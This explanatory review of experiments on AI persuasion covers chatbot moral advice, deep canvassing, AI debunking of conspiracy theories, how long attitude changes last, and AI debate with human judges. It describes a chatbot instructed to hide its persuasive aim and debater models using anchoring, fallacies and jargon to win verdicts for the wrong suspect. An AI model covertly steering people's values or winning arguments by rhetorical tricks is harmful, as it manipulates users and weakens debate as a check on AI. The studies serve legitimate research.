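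Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, ran a similar experiment in Japan and compared the results with a separate survey of 111 people who had received no advice, of whom 50.5% approved of the sacrifice in Switch and 22.5% in Push. Advice shifted verdicts on Switch but made no significant difference to Push. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not overcome the negative feelings that pushing someone arouses. However, Ikeda analysed everyone's answers, including those of people who may have barely read the advice, whereas the American analysis left some participants out. It is therefore unclear whether the Japanese participants had firmer views on Push or whether the American result partly reflects those exclusions.

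### Advice without reasons

In a second American experiment, with 1,269 people, Krügel and colleagues removed ChatGPT's argument and left only its recommendation, which worked just as well. Of those who read only the recommendation, 77% approved of pushing the stranger when ChatGPT supported it and 23% when ChatGPT opposed it. With the argument included, the figures were 70% and 27%, and the differences between the two versions could easily be due to chance. The researchers think people find dilemmas so unpleasant that they welcome any advice that gets them out of one.

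Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found much the same with more ordinary problems. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. In their second study, 490 people in Britain answered a problem like this, tried out an AI adviser, and then answered again after reading its advice. For half of them, the researchers had told the adviser to be useless. When one participant asked it about lazy teammates, it suggested daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant. People rated this adviser as much less trustworthy, but its advice on the moral problem looked sensible and changed their answers as much as the good adviser's did.

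The third study, with 663 people, varied the adviser's reasons for recommending the selfish option. Some people read four sentences of sensible reasons, and others read only the recommendation and a restatement of the problem. Both groups moved about 8 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. A third group read absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and resent a low price, and moved about 7 points away from the selfish option.

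Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice if it seems good enough, without weighing the reasons much further. The third study had no group that answered twice without advice, so some of the 8 points may come from a second look at the problem. Still, if people were weighing the reasons, advice with sensible reasons should have been more persuasive than advice with none. Perhaps the reasons didn't help because anyone can see the case for an extra $100 without being told. In the political trials, by contrast, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and people probably hadn't heard many of those claims before.

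If a recommendation without reasons can change a verdict, an experiment that compares an argument with no advice will overstate the argument's effect. A fairer test compares two arguments for the same conclusion. The results with absurd reasons show that people check what they read, but a program that writes fluent, sensible prose will pass that check.

### Scoring rules and outcomes separately

Advice on a single case may change only the verdict on that case. To find out whether a chatbot had changed people's broader moral outlook, researchers at Cambridge and the University of Queensland used process dissociation. This method separately scores people's deontological tendency to follow moral rules, such as the rule against harming people, and their utilitarian tendency to go by overall results.

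The method needs two kinds of dilemma. In an incongruent dilemma, the rule forbids a harmful act that would lead to a better outcome. Nora's ventilator case is incongruent because taking the machine from one patient would give it to another with better odds. In a congruent dilemma, the rule forbids the act and the outcome would also be worse, as it would be if the second patient had *worse* odds.

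The model assumes that a person's concern for outcomes decides their answer with probability *U*. If it doesn't, their concern for the rule leads them to reject the harm with probability *D*. If neither does, they accept the harm. The chances of rejecting it are therefore

congruent: U + (1 − U) × D

incongruent: (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *U*, and dividing the second by (1 − *U*) then gives *D*. Suppose Nora answers 20 dilemmas of each kind and rejects the harm in 17 of the congruent ones (85%) and 11 of the incongruent ones (55%). Her scores are

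U = 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30

D = 0.55 / 0.70 ≈ 0.79

A colleague of Nora's might also reject the harm in 11 incongruent dilemmas, but in only 12 of the congruent ones. An ordinary trolley experiment, which uses only incongruent dilemmas, would give him and Nora the same score. Process dissociation gives him a *U* of 0.05 and a *D* of about 0.58. He cares less than she does about both rules and outcomes, and accepts a lot of harm that does no good.

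However, the scores still come from yes-or-no answers. Someone who says no to every harmful act out of caution gets a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 1, the same scores as someone who does so on strict principle. For a perfect utilitarian, *D* is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that reasoned from rules and one that reasoned from outcomes. In their first study, 124 people judged ten congruent and ten incongruent dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and then judged it again. They exchanged only two or three messages per dilemma on average. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without a chatbot.

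The table shows how far apart the two groups were, in standard deviations. They had started out almost level.

| Score | Which group scored higher | Just after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Rule-based chatbot | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian | Outcome-based chatbot | 0.98 | 0.73 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.90 means the average person who talked to the rule-based chatbot had a higher deontological score than about 82% of those who talked to the other one. After two weeks, the figure fell to about 70%. For the utilitarian score, the equivalent figures are about 84% and 77%.

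Each gap is between groups that the chatbots had pulled in different directions, so it may be larger than the effect of either chatbot alone. The second study, with 274 Americans, included a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations, and the outcome-based one raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. The rule-based chatbot also lowered utilitarian scores by 0.75, although it had no significant effect on them in the first study.

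These are large effects for a few messages per case. Lyu and colleagues take the two-week result as a sign that people had internalised the chatbot's arguments and weren't just going along with it. The result is evidence against mere politeness, since the chatbot was no longer there. But people were judging the same 20 dilemmas for the third time. Although the researchers consider two weeks long enough to limit the role of memory, someone who has discussed a case and settled on an answer may remember the answer long after forgetting the discussion. They may then repeat it without having become more utilitarian about anything else. Using new dilemmas at the follow-up would have shown whether people's views had changed beyond the original cases.

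### From dilemmas to policies

Immediately after the dilemmas, people in the second study rated 11 new policies that their local government might adopt, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on most private guns, and the use of torture on terrorists. Neither chatbot had been asked to argue about policy. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot, by raising deontological scores, made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and reduced their agreement with ten. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant effect of this kind on any policy. The researchers had predicted both results, reasoning that people who focus on rules would avoid the moral risk of approving something new, while people who focus on outcomes would still disagree about what the outcomes would be.

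These results are weaker than they sound because they are indirect effects. For each policy, the analysis multiplies two numbers. One is how far the chatbot raised the deontological score, which was about 0.63 compared with the control group. The other is how much lower people's support tends to be for each extra point on that score. For agreement with abortion rights, the reported effect of −0.52 on a seven-point scale implies roughly

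0.63 × (−0.83) ≈ −0.52

The experiment establishes only the first number. The second is a correlation that could exist for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Religious people, for example, might score high on rules and also oppose abortion. The product would then be negative even if raising someone's score did not change their view of abortion. Directly comparing average support between the groups would be a more convincing test.

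It is also suspicious that the deontological score predicted opposition to torture, gun control and abortion rights alike. This might reflect concern for moral rules, as the researchers expected, or a habit of saying no, which raises the score and would also lower support for any new policy.

### Ratings that were already likely to move

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested a chatbot with a hidden goal. They recruited 53 people, most of them young, through the University of Hong Kong. Each person read eight short cases, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, and rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9. After each rating, they spoke with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the case again. The chatbot discussed the case in four of the conversations and, as a control, chatted about something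 harmless, such as cats and dogs, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases once more.

This chatbot resembles the program that talked to Nora, except that nobody had searched for its best messages. Its instructions were to sound neutral and never reveal which way it was pushing. It was to bring up considerations such as irreversible harm and neglected alternatives if a person's rating was below 5, and the person's motives and the pressure they were under if the rating was above 5. These points can all be fair, but the chatbot chose them for the direction they would push the rating. The table gives the average ratings of the 26 people who returned and had experienced both kinds of persuasion.

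| Cases | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Control | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway. A rating partly reflects someone's settled view and partly chance, such as their mood or how they read the sentence. The cases someone rated high include more where chance pushed the rating up than down. When they rate those cases again, chance is as likely to push the rating down as up, so the average falls. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

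We can estimate how much it might matter. Without any persuasion, the expected second rating is

average + *r* × (first rating − average)

where *r* is the correlation between ratings of the same case on the two occasions. Take the control average of 5.4 as typical, and guess that *r* is 0.7 over two weeks. A first rating of 7.49 would then fall to about 6.86, which is further than the lenient cases actually fell. A first rating of 3.19 would rise to about 3.85, a bit less than half of the rise in the strict cases. The true correlation could be higher or lower, but on this guess regression could explain all of the lasting shift towards leniency and much of the shift towards strictness.

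The flat control ratings in the table don't rule this out, because they combine high and low first ratings. These regress in opposite directions, so the changes cancel out. Teng and colleagues recognised the problem and, in their supplement, split the control cases by whether the first rating was above or below 5.

These matched controls barely changed during the five-minute conversations, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the effect on leniency was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Part of the effect may come from thinking about the case. After five minutes discussing cats and dogs, people can repeat their earlier rating, but after discussing the case they are more likely to reconsider it, and reconsidered ratings regress toward the mean. A neutral conversation about the same case would have been a better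 control.

The check on the two-week result doesn't show that the persuasion lasted. The researchers compared the second rating with the third and found that high control ratings fell over the two weeks, while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed the same. They took this as proof of a lasting effect, but the gap between the two groups must have shrunk. Suppose the chatbot lowers a rating from 7.5 to 6.9 and it stays there, while a similar control rating is still 7.5 at the second rating but falls to 6.9 by the third. The chatbot has then made no difference by the end. To show a lasting effect, the researchers would need to compare the matched groups from the first rating to the third, and they don't report that comparison.

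The claim that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks has the same weakness. The further changes weren't significant, and they were in the direction expected from regression to the mean. The result for strictness is more promising because the shift was much larger, but few people gave low ratings in the first place. The simplest remedy would have been to choose the chatbot's direction by a coin toss. The chatbot would then have argued for raising half of the high ratings, and regression would have affected both halves equally. Lyu and colleagues assigned their chatbots at random, so their results don't have this problem.

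Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment each offender deserved. When the chatbot argued for leniency, people rated the act as less immoral but didn't significantly reduce the punishment. The researchers point out that the chatbot's instructions targeted only the immorality ratings. Still, one might expect people who really saw an act as more excusable to punish it less.

### Did people notice the persuasion?

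After each conversation, people rated how likeable and convincing the chatbot was. The persuasive chatbot and the one that chatted about pets got similar ratings, and Teng and colleagues conclude that people weren't aware of the influence. That doesn't follow, because people can like a car salesman and find him convincing while knowing that he wants to sell them a car. It is also unclear what "convincing" means for a conversation about whether cats are better than dogs.

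The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that the ratings were equal. With 53 people rating both chatbots, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.39 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one. Asking people whether the chatbot had been trying to change their rating, and in which direction, would have been more informative. Correct guesses about the direction only half the time would be good evidence that the goal had stayed hidden.

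### Cases that few people feel strongly about

The two trials with follow-ups had small samples. In the first study by Lyu and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in deontological scores at two weeks runs from about 0.2 to 0.9 standard deviations. The true effect at two weeks could be slight or as large as the immediate one, so the study doesn't show how quickly the effect fades.

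The choice of cases matters more for whether people can be argued into almost any value. Teng and colleagues picked cases that people in a pilot study had rated near the middle of the scale, to leave room for movement both ways. The pilot participants weren't very sure of those ratings, with average confidence between 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9, depending on the case. One case is a father who requires his son to become an airline pilot like him, which would be an odd thing to have a deep conviction about. The chatbot argued only for more moderate ratings and never tried to persuade anyone that a serious wrong was fine or that a trivial one was monstrous.

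None of these trials measured beforehand whether people saw their view as a moral conviction, so they can't show whether conviction would have protected anyone. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 770 Italians had four weekly conversations with a language model about climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics. After each conversation, they rated how strongly they held their initial position, and these ratings stayed fairly stable. But the first rating came after the first conversation, so it would have missed any drop during that conversation. The website also offered people ready-made replies challenging what the model said, which may have helped them resist.

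It is hard to guess how people would respond if the cases were real. The participants' answers about trolleys affected no one, and Nora would presumably think harder about a vote that could lead to a patient's death. But if people take advice because it relieves them of a painful choice, as Krügel and colleagues suggest, she might welcome it more than the participants did.

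## Follow-up studies of how long changed attitudes last

The trials on moral dilemmas followed people for two weeks at most, while studies of prejudice, conspiracy theories and government policy have followed participants for one to ten months. These longer studies found that a single conversation of about ten minutes can still have an effect months later, but the share of the effect that lasts varies widely. People who lost some of their belief in a conspiracy theory had not regained it after two months, whereas more than half of the change in people's views on a policy disappeared within a month.

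### Deep canvassing

In deep canvassing, the canvasser asks for the voter's own view, listens without criticising it, and swaps personal stories about the issue, whereas an ordinary political canvasser argues for one side. A 2014 study reported that a short doorstep conversation had a lasting effect on people's opinions of gay marriage, but the journal *Science* retracted it after its first author admitted falsifying parts of it. According to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who had tried to repeat the study, found the problems.

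The two political scientists then ran a study of their own, which Broockman and Kalla (2016) describe in *Durably reducing transphobia*. Miami-Dade County in Florida had just banned discrimination against transgender people, and campaigners feared a backlash. Their canvassers followed these steps:

1. Knock unannounced, ask for the voter on the list, and say which organisation the visit is for.
2. Tell the voter that there might be a vote on repealing the law, and ask what they think and why.
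3. Show a short video with arguments on both sides and explain what "transgender" means. Canvassers who are transgender mention it here.
4. Ask the voter about a time when other people judged them for being different.
5. Encourage the voter to see that experience as a window onto what transgender people go through.
6. Ask whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and how.

First, 1,825 voters completed an online survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. The researchers then randomly assigned some households to the conversation described above and others to one about recycling. Only 501 people across the two groups came to the door. The recycling visits let the researchers identify who in the comparison group would open the door, so they could compare only people the canvassers had met. They surveyed these people again after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months, hiding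 the relevant questions among dozens of others.

People who had the conversation about transgender people felt about 10 points warmer towards them on a "feeling thermometer" than the control group did. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. On an index of several questions, the two groups still differed in every survey. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about half to one and a half times the estimated effect.

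The evidence on the law itself is weaker. The first two surveys found no difference in support for it. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition from the six-week survey onwards. In that survey, the canvassed group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to +3 (interval about 0.04 to 0.68, calculated from the test statistic). At three months it was 0.30 points more supportive (about 0.00 to 0.60, calculated the same way). The researchers registered the new wording before using it, but only after finding no difference with the old wording.

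They also tested whether the change would withstand opposing arguments, which is part of what psychologists mean by attitude strength. In the six-week survey, everyone watched a real campaign advertisement against such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the canvassed group stayed about 0.40 points ahead. By three months, the advertisement's effect had gone and most of the gap between the groups remained.

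### The same conversation without the stories

Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, tested which part of the conversation mattered. Over three experiments, 230 canvassers spoke with 6,869 voters in seven U.S. locations. In the first experiment, on unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers only made arguments, while others made the same arguments but also exchanged stories and listened without judging. Arguments alone had no detectable effect. When canvassers added the stories and listening, prejudice and opposition to inclusive policies fell by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months.

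That is a small effect. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person who had the full conversation was more accepting than about 53% of the people who hadn't. The other two experiments, on attitudes towards transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations. If people's thermometer ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 10-point change would be 0.4 standard deviations. The 2016 study, which was much smaller, may therefore have overestimated what the method usually achieves.

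The result shows that the stories probably helped, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect from the arguments. An experiment that can only just detect an effect of 0.08 could easily miss one of 0.04.

Kalla and Broockman attribute the result to people's desire to protect their self-image. Giving in to an argument means admitting a mistake, and it can make people feel manipulated. An argument is also explicit, so a listener can look for a reply. If a canvasser says that immigrants are a small share of the population, a voter can answer that they still compete for jobs. People tend to see a story as less manipulative. It is also harder to say what would refute a story, which seems to be part of why the method works.

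Kalla and Broockman say that their explanation of the method does not require the stories to have any particular content. All their experiments tried to reduce prejudice, but a canvasser who listened just as kindly and then described a crime by an unauthorized immigrant might be able to increase it.

### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, could use evidence to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that evidence could do little against these beliefs because they satisfy emotional needs, such as a wish for control. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. The model summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that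 it was true. A randomly chosen group then had a three-round conversation in which the model tried to refute their particular evidence, while the rest discussed a neutral topic with it. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

In the first of two experiments, the conversation lowered belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral chat (interval 13.8 to 19.7). The researchers surveyed participants again after ten days and two months. Between the end of the conversation and the two-month survey, belief changed by an estimated 0.03 points, give or take about 2.3. About 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

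The effect was smaller among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, at 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4).

The figures above come from the original version of the article, and some will change slightly. *Science* has issued a warning about the article, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The published analysis had not screened participants exactly as the article described, and an error in merging code had added spurious rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second. They still report a fall in belief of about 20% that lasts two months.

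Other experiments support the immediate effect. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced it twice. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people, found that it also occurs when people think they are talking to a human. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, found it for beliefs with deep roots in religious and ethnic prejudice. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, it also occurs with theories that are still new. The two experiments randomly assigned 1,514 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the 2024 attempt to kill Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk to three groups, one of which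 talked with the chatbot about their theory. There is less evidence for the two-month result, because Costello and colleagues followed up only their first experiment.

### Policy attitudes after one month and after ten

Changes in attitudes to policies faded much faster. In the 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after they had talked with GPT-4o about British policies. By then, 36% of the immediate effect remained for the first conversation people had and 42% for the second.

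Hackenburg and colleagues ran a longer follow-up of the contest between AI and expert humans. In September 2026 they asked everyone who had taken part to answer the same policy questions again, and 2,782 people did, at least five months after taking part and a median of ten months after. The table gives the effects in points, relative to people who had a neutral chat.

| Persuader | Just after the conversation | At the follow-up | 95% interval at the follow-up |
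|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive than the humans, who no longer had a detectable effect. An estimated 14% of the AI's initial effect remained, compared with 5% of the humans', but the human figure is very uncertain. If the humans had also kept 14%, their effect would have been about 1 point, well inside the interval.

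The effect on behaviour disappeared too. About four and a half months after talking with an AI or a canvasser about Save the Children, people received another £1 and could again give any of it to the charity. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on this second decision.

### A fast fall and a slow tail

The one-month and ten-month results don't fit a constant rate of decay. If people kept 42% of the effect each month, the share left after ten months would be

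0.42^10 ≈ 0.0002

or 0.02%. A 12.9-point effect would have shrunk to about two thousandths of a point. Even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect, which is more than a hundred times as much.

The two results are easiest to reconcile if most of the effect disappears quickly and the rest fades slowly. If 42% is left after one month and 14% after ten, the average loss over the last nine months is only about 11% a month. A constant loss of 18% a month would also leave 14% after ten months, but it would leave 82% after the first month, about twice what the 2025 study found.

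Another possibility is that 14% of the effect never fades at all, and the other 86% disappears within a few months. Both versions match the two measurements, but they differ at other times:

| Share of the effect left after | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, keeping 42% each month | 42% | 7% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Fast fall, then a loss of 11% a month | 42% | 33% | 14% | 3% |
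| Fast fall to a permanent 14% | 42% | 17% | 14% | 14% |

A survey at three months would be a good way to tell them apart.

All this assumes that the people in the second study would also have lost more than half of the effect in a month. But they talked about different policies, for longer, and with different, mostly newer models. Some were followed up after only five months, which may slightly inflate the late figure. The follow-up was also not preregistered, so the researchers hadn't committed to an analysis in advance.

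The averages could also hide large differences between people. The average would be 14% if everyone kept a seventh of their change, or if one person in seven kept all of it and the others kept none. The second case would matter more to someone who wants a few committed converts. It would also make the average effect fall quickly and then slowly, even though no individual's attitude followed that curve, because the people who change back soonest would drop out of the effect first.

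Repeated conversations could keep someone persuaded even if the effect of each one fades. Suppose an AI talks to someone once a month, each conversation adds 12.9 points, and each addition fades as in one of the last two rows of the table. Just after the tenth conversation, the total would be between 35 and 44 points. This estimate is surely too high, because the AI would run out of new things to say and the person might get tired of it. In Carrillo and colleagues' weekly conversations, the strength of people's positions stayed fairly stable. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test repeated conversations.

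### Why some changes last

Psychologists have long held that a change of attitude lasts longer when it comes from careful thought. Broockman and Kalla designed their conversation around this idea, with repeated requests for voters to explain themselves. The AI trials allow a rough test. The AI's long, instant replies probably left people less time to think critically than a human's short, slow ones, so its effect should have faded faster if the theory is right. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign of that. But their follow-up estimate for the human effect was so uncertain that anywhere from none to about a quarter of the original effect could have remained, so the result can't rule out the theory.

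Taking an active part may do more than careful thought to make a changed attitude last. People who describe their own experience, or find their own reasons for a new view, may come to see it as theirs. Strandberg and colleagues saw signs of this when people defended survey answers they had never given. In deep canvassing, though, voters may not need to relate the issue to their own lives. In one version of Kalla and Broockman's second experiment, canvassers shared only stories that other people told in a video, and this also reduced prejudice. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) separates the kinds of story and favours "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

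New information could also explain a lasting change, since people can't easily unlearn a fact that undermines their view. This fits the conspiracy experiments well. Someone who believes in a plot because of one suspicious photograph loses that reason after learning how the photograph came about, and is unlikely to regain it. *Just the facts* varied the debunking conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect still appeared in most of the variations. Information explains the policy results less well, because those conversations were also full of facts and most of the effect still vanished. Perhaps people remember the one fact that answers their main reason for a belief but forget a long list of facts.

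Some of the apparent persuasion may have been a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain this way. That is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted, but the argument doesn't apply to the 11 that didn't. If part of the immediate effect was politeness towards a partner who had just spent 14 minutes making a case, its disappearance would look like a fast early fall in persuasion. Real persuasion would then be smaller than the headline figures but more durable. A demand effect is less likely in the canvassing studies, because people answered days or months later in a survey that seemed unrelated. Canvassers who used only arguments also wanted people to give the same answer and didn't get it, which is further evidence against a demand effect.

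People who answer follow-up surveys may differ from those who don't. About 69% of the participants in the policy experiments returned, and 77% of the voters who had come to the door in Miami answered the last survey. If the people who missed the policy follow-up had kept none of their change, the average effect would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked with an AI or a human, and AI's lead remained when the researchers adjusted for missing participants.

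### Why deep canvassing seems to fade less

Deep canvassing appears to keep its effect for three or four months, while a conversation about policy loses most of its effect in one month. Part of this contrast comes from when the researchers measured attitudes. The AI trials measured them as soon as the conversation ended, whereas Broockman and Kalla's first survey came three days later. If much of the effect of any conversation disappears by the next morning, Broockman and Kalla would have missed that early drop and measured only the slower decline that followed.

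How durable an effect looks also depends on its initial size. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations is about 2 points on a 100-point scale if attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points. That is almost exactly what remained of the AI's effect after a median of ten months. The AI conversation looks fragile because it lost 11 points, but the average canvassing conversation may never have gained those points. Fading is also harder to detect when the effect is small, and detecting a drop from 2 points to 1 would require an experiment with thousands of people.

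There may still be a real difference. Deep canvassing tries to change how people feel about a group, and those feelings may be involved whenever the group comes up. An opinion about public-sector pay may depend on a few figures that people soon forget, and they will hear opposing arguments in the news. But in one trial, an AI told to use deep canvassing persuaded people less than one simply told to be persuasive. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same issue with the same follow-up dates, so the effects of subject, method and timing can't be separated.

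### Lasting errors and brief ones

How long a changed attitude lasts does not measure how manipulative the persuasion was. The most durable change in these studies is probably also the most defensible, since people gave up poorly supported theories after hearing evidence against them. But a false claim that nobody corrects could last just as long, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite newer work in which AI persuaded people to *adopt* conspiracy beliefs.

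The fading of a changed attitude also doesn't show that the original change was a mistake. Nora, the ethics committee member, might return to her old view of the ventilator rule because she has forgotten the argument or because she has thought of a good objection to it. Researchers could tell these cases apart by showing people the same argument again at the follow-up. People who had forgotten it should change their minds again, but people who had thought of a good objection should not.

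A changed attitude can also affect decisions before it fades. Save the Children kept the money that people gave after the first conversation, even though the conversation no longer affected what they gave four and a half months later. The judge in an AI debate decides within minutes of the last argument, when these effects are largest. If the hospital's committee meets the morning after Nora's conversation, it could change the rule and move a ventilator before she has had time to change her mind back.

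## Experiments on AI debate with human judges

Nora, the ethics committee member, heard only one side, so nobody in the conversation had a reason to object when the chat program called the patient on the ventilator "the current occupant". In a debate, a second AI system could win by objecting to the phrase. Two experiments found that people judged factual claims more accurately after hearing AI systems argue both sides, while a single AI advisor didn't help them overall. But another experiment found that a debater could win votes through its style of argument. None of the experiments asked human judges to decide a moral question.

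Early results depended on what the debaters knew. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2022, short debates failed to improve people's answers to hard reading questions. A year later, debate did better than a single advisor when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024 Khan and colleagues, who also hid the text from the judge, found that debates between stronger models led weaker judges to more accurate verdicts. Making the debaters more persuasive raised accuracy further, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the truthful side more.

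### Winning votes in a detective story

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater can win votes with techniques that work regardless of the truth. They used four detective stories with known solutions. One language model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. Each model described the scene, argued its case and then answered its opponent. The models could choose which facts to stress, but the researchers told them not to invent any. The judges, who hadn't read the story, earned a bonus for picking the real culprit.

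In most of the debates, one side used one of four techniques. The figures show how far each technique moved verdicts towards the side that used it:

- Anchoring exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first (9.2 points).
- Fallacies include false dilemmas and misstatements of the opponent's view (7.1 points).
- Jargon is technical or legal-sounding language that adds nothing to the argument (7.2 points).
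- Extra length came with one additional reason for the accusation (11.1 points).

Across all four techniques, the average shift among 369 judges was 8.6 points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single technique had a statistically significant effect, because only a fraction of the judges saw each one. The differences between techniques could also easily be due to chance.

The 8.6 points are half the difference between how often people sided with the first speaker when that speaker used a technique (67%) and when the second speaker did (50%). Switching the technique from one speaker to the other therefore changed about one verdict in six, although the facts of the story stayed the same.

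Before showing the debates to people, the researchers had six language models judge each one with and without the technique. They kept the version with the technique only if at least one model switched towards the side using it and none switched away. Otherwise they generated a new version. This was a small search using models as stand-ins for human judges, so the measured effect is probably larger than these techniques would produce without screening, though a determined adversary would search much harder. The plain debates weren't screened this way, so some of the effect may come from selecting persuasive drafts rather than from the techniques.

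A more serious limitation is that the opponent couldn't respond to the technique. To make each manipulated debate, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments and left the other side's turns unchanged. If the first speaker now used a false dilemma, the second speaker's reply still answered the original argument. In a real debate, an opponent could have named the fallacy or called the jargon empty. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can influence judgments even when the other side has a chance to respond, but their experiment shows only that the judges didn't correct for these techniques on their own.

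### Few judges noticed

After giving their verdicts, the judges answered questions about bias in the debate. Among those who had seen a manipulated debate, 30% correctly said which side was biased, and 11% identified the technique. The judges who correctly identified the biased side had voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others.

This might mean that noticing a trick protects people from it. But the questions came after the verdict, so judges who had rejected an argument for other reasons might have been more inclined to call it biased. To separate the two explanations, researchers could warn a random half of the judges about the technique before the debate.

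The order of speakers may have mattered more than any technique. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and the second pair may have been harder. The first speaker won more often in both pairs, as we would expect if going first helps, but four stories are too few to be sure.

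If the two groups were about the same size, overall accuracy was only about 52%, barely better than chance. Of the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Telling judges to look for such evidence might help, though those who did so unprompted may have been more careful readers.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

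Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate helped people with opposing beliefs about COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. Each judge decided whether a claim was true, questioned two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides and could cite sources, and then decided again. In other sessions, the judge questioned a single AI advisor that argued for a randomly chosen answer, so it was right about half the time. Researchers call this consultancy. The study included 448 sessions of each kind.

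| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Mainstream judges' final answers were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For the sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could be due to chance. The difference between the groups was also not significant (p = 0.13) in an analysis that accounted for the same people judging several claims, so it isn't clear that debate helps one group more. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

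Hearing both sides seems to have helped judges most when they started with the correct answer. When a lone advisor argued against that answer, mainstream judges kept it only 39.5% of the time. In debates, where someone also defended it, they kept it about 87% of the time.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic, but not by as much as it might seem. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability that someone gives an answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score

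0.5² = 0.25

Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they talked to a single advisor (lower is better). Their stated confidence was slightly more informative than always answering 50% after debate, and considerably less informative than that after consultancy.

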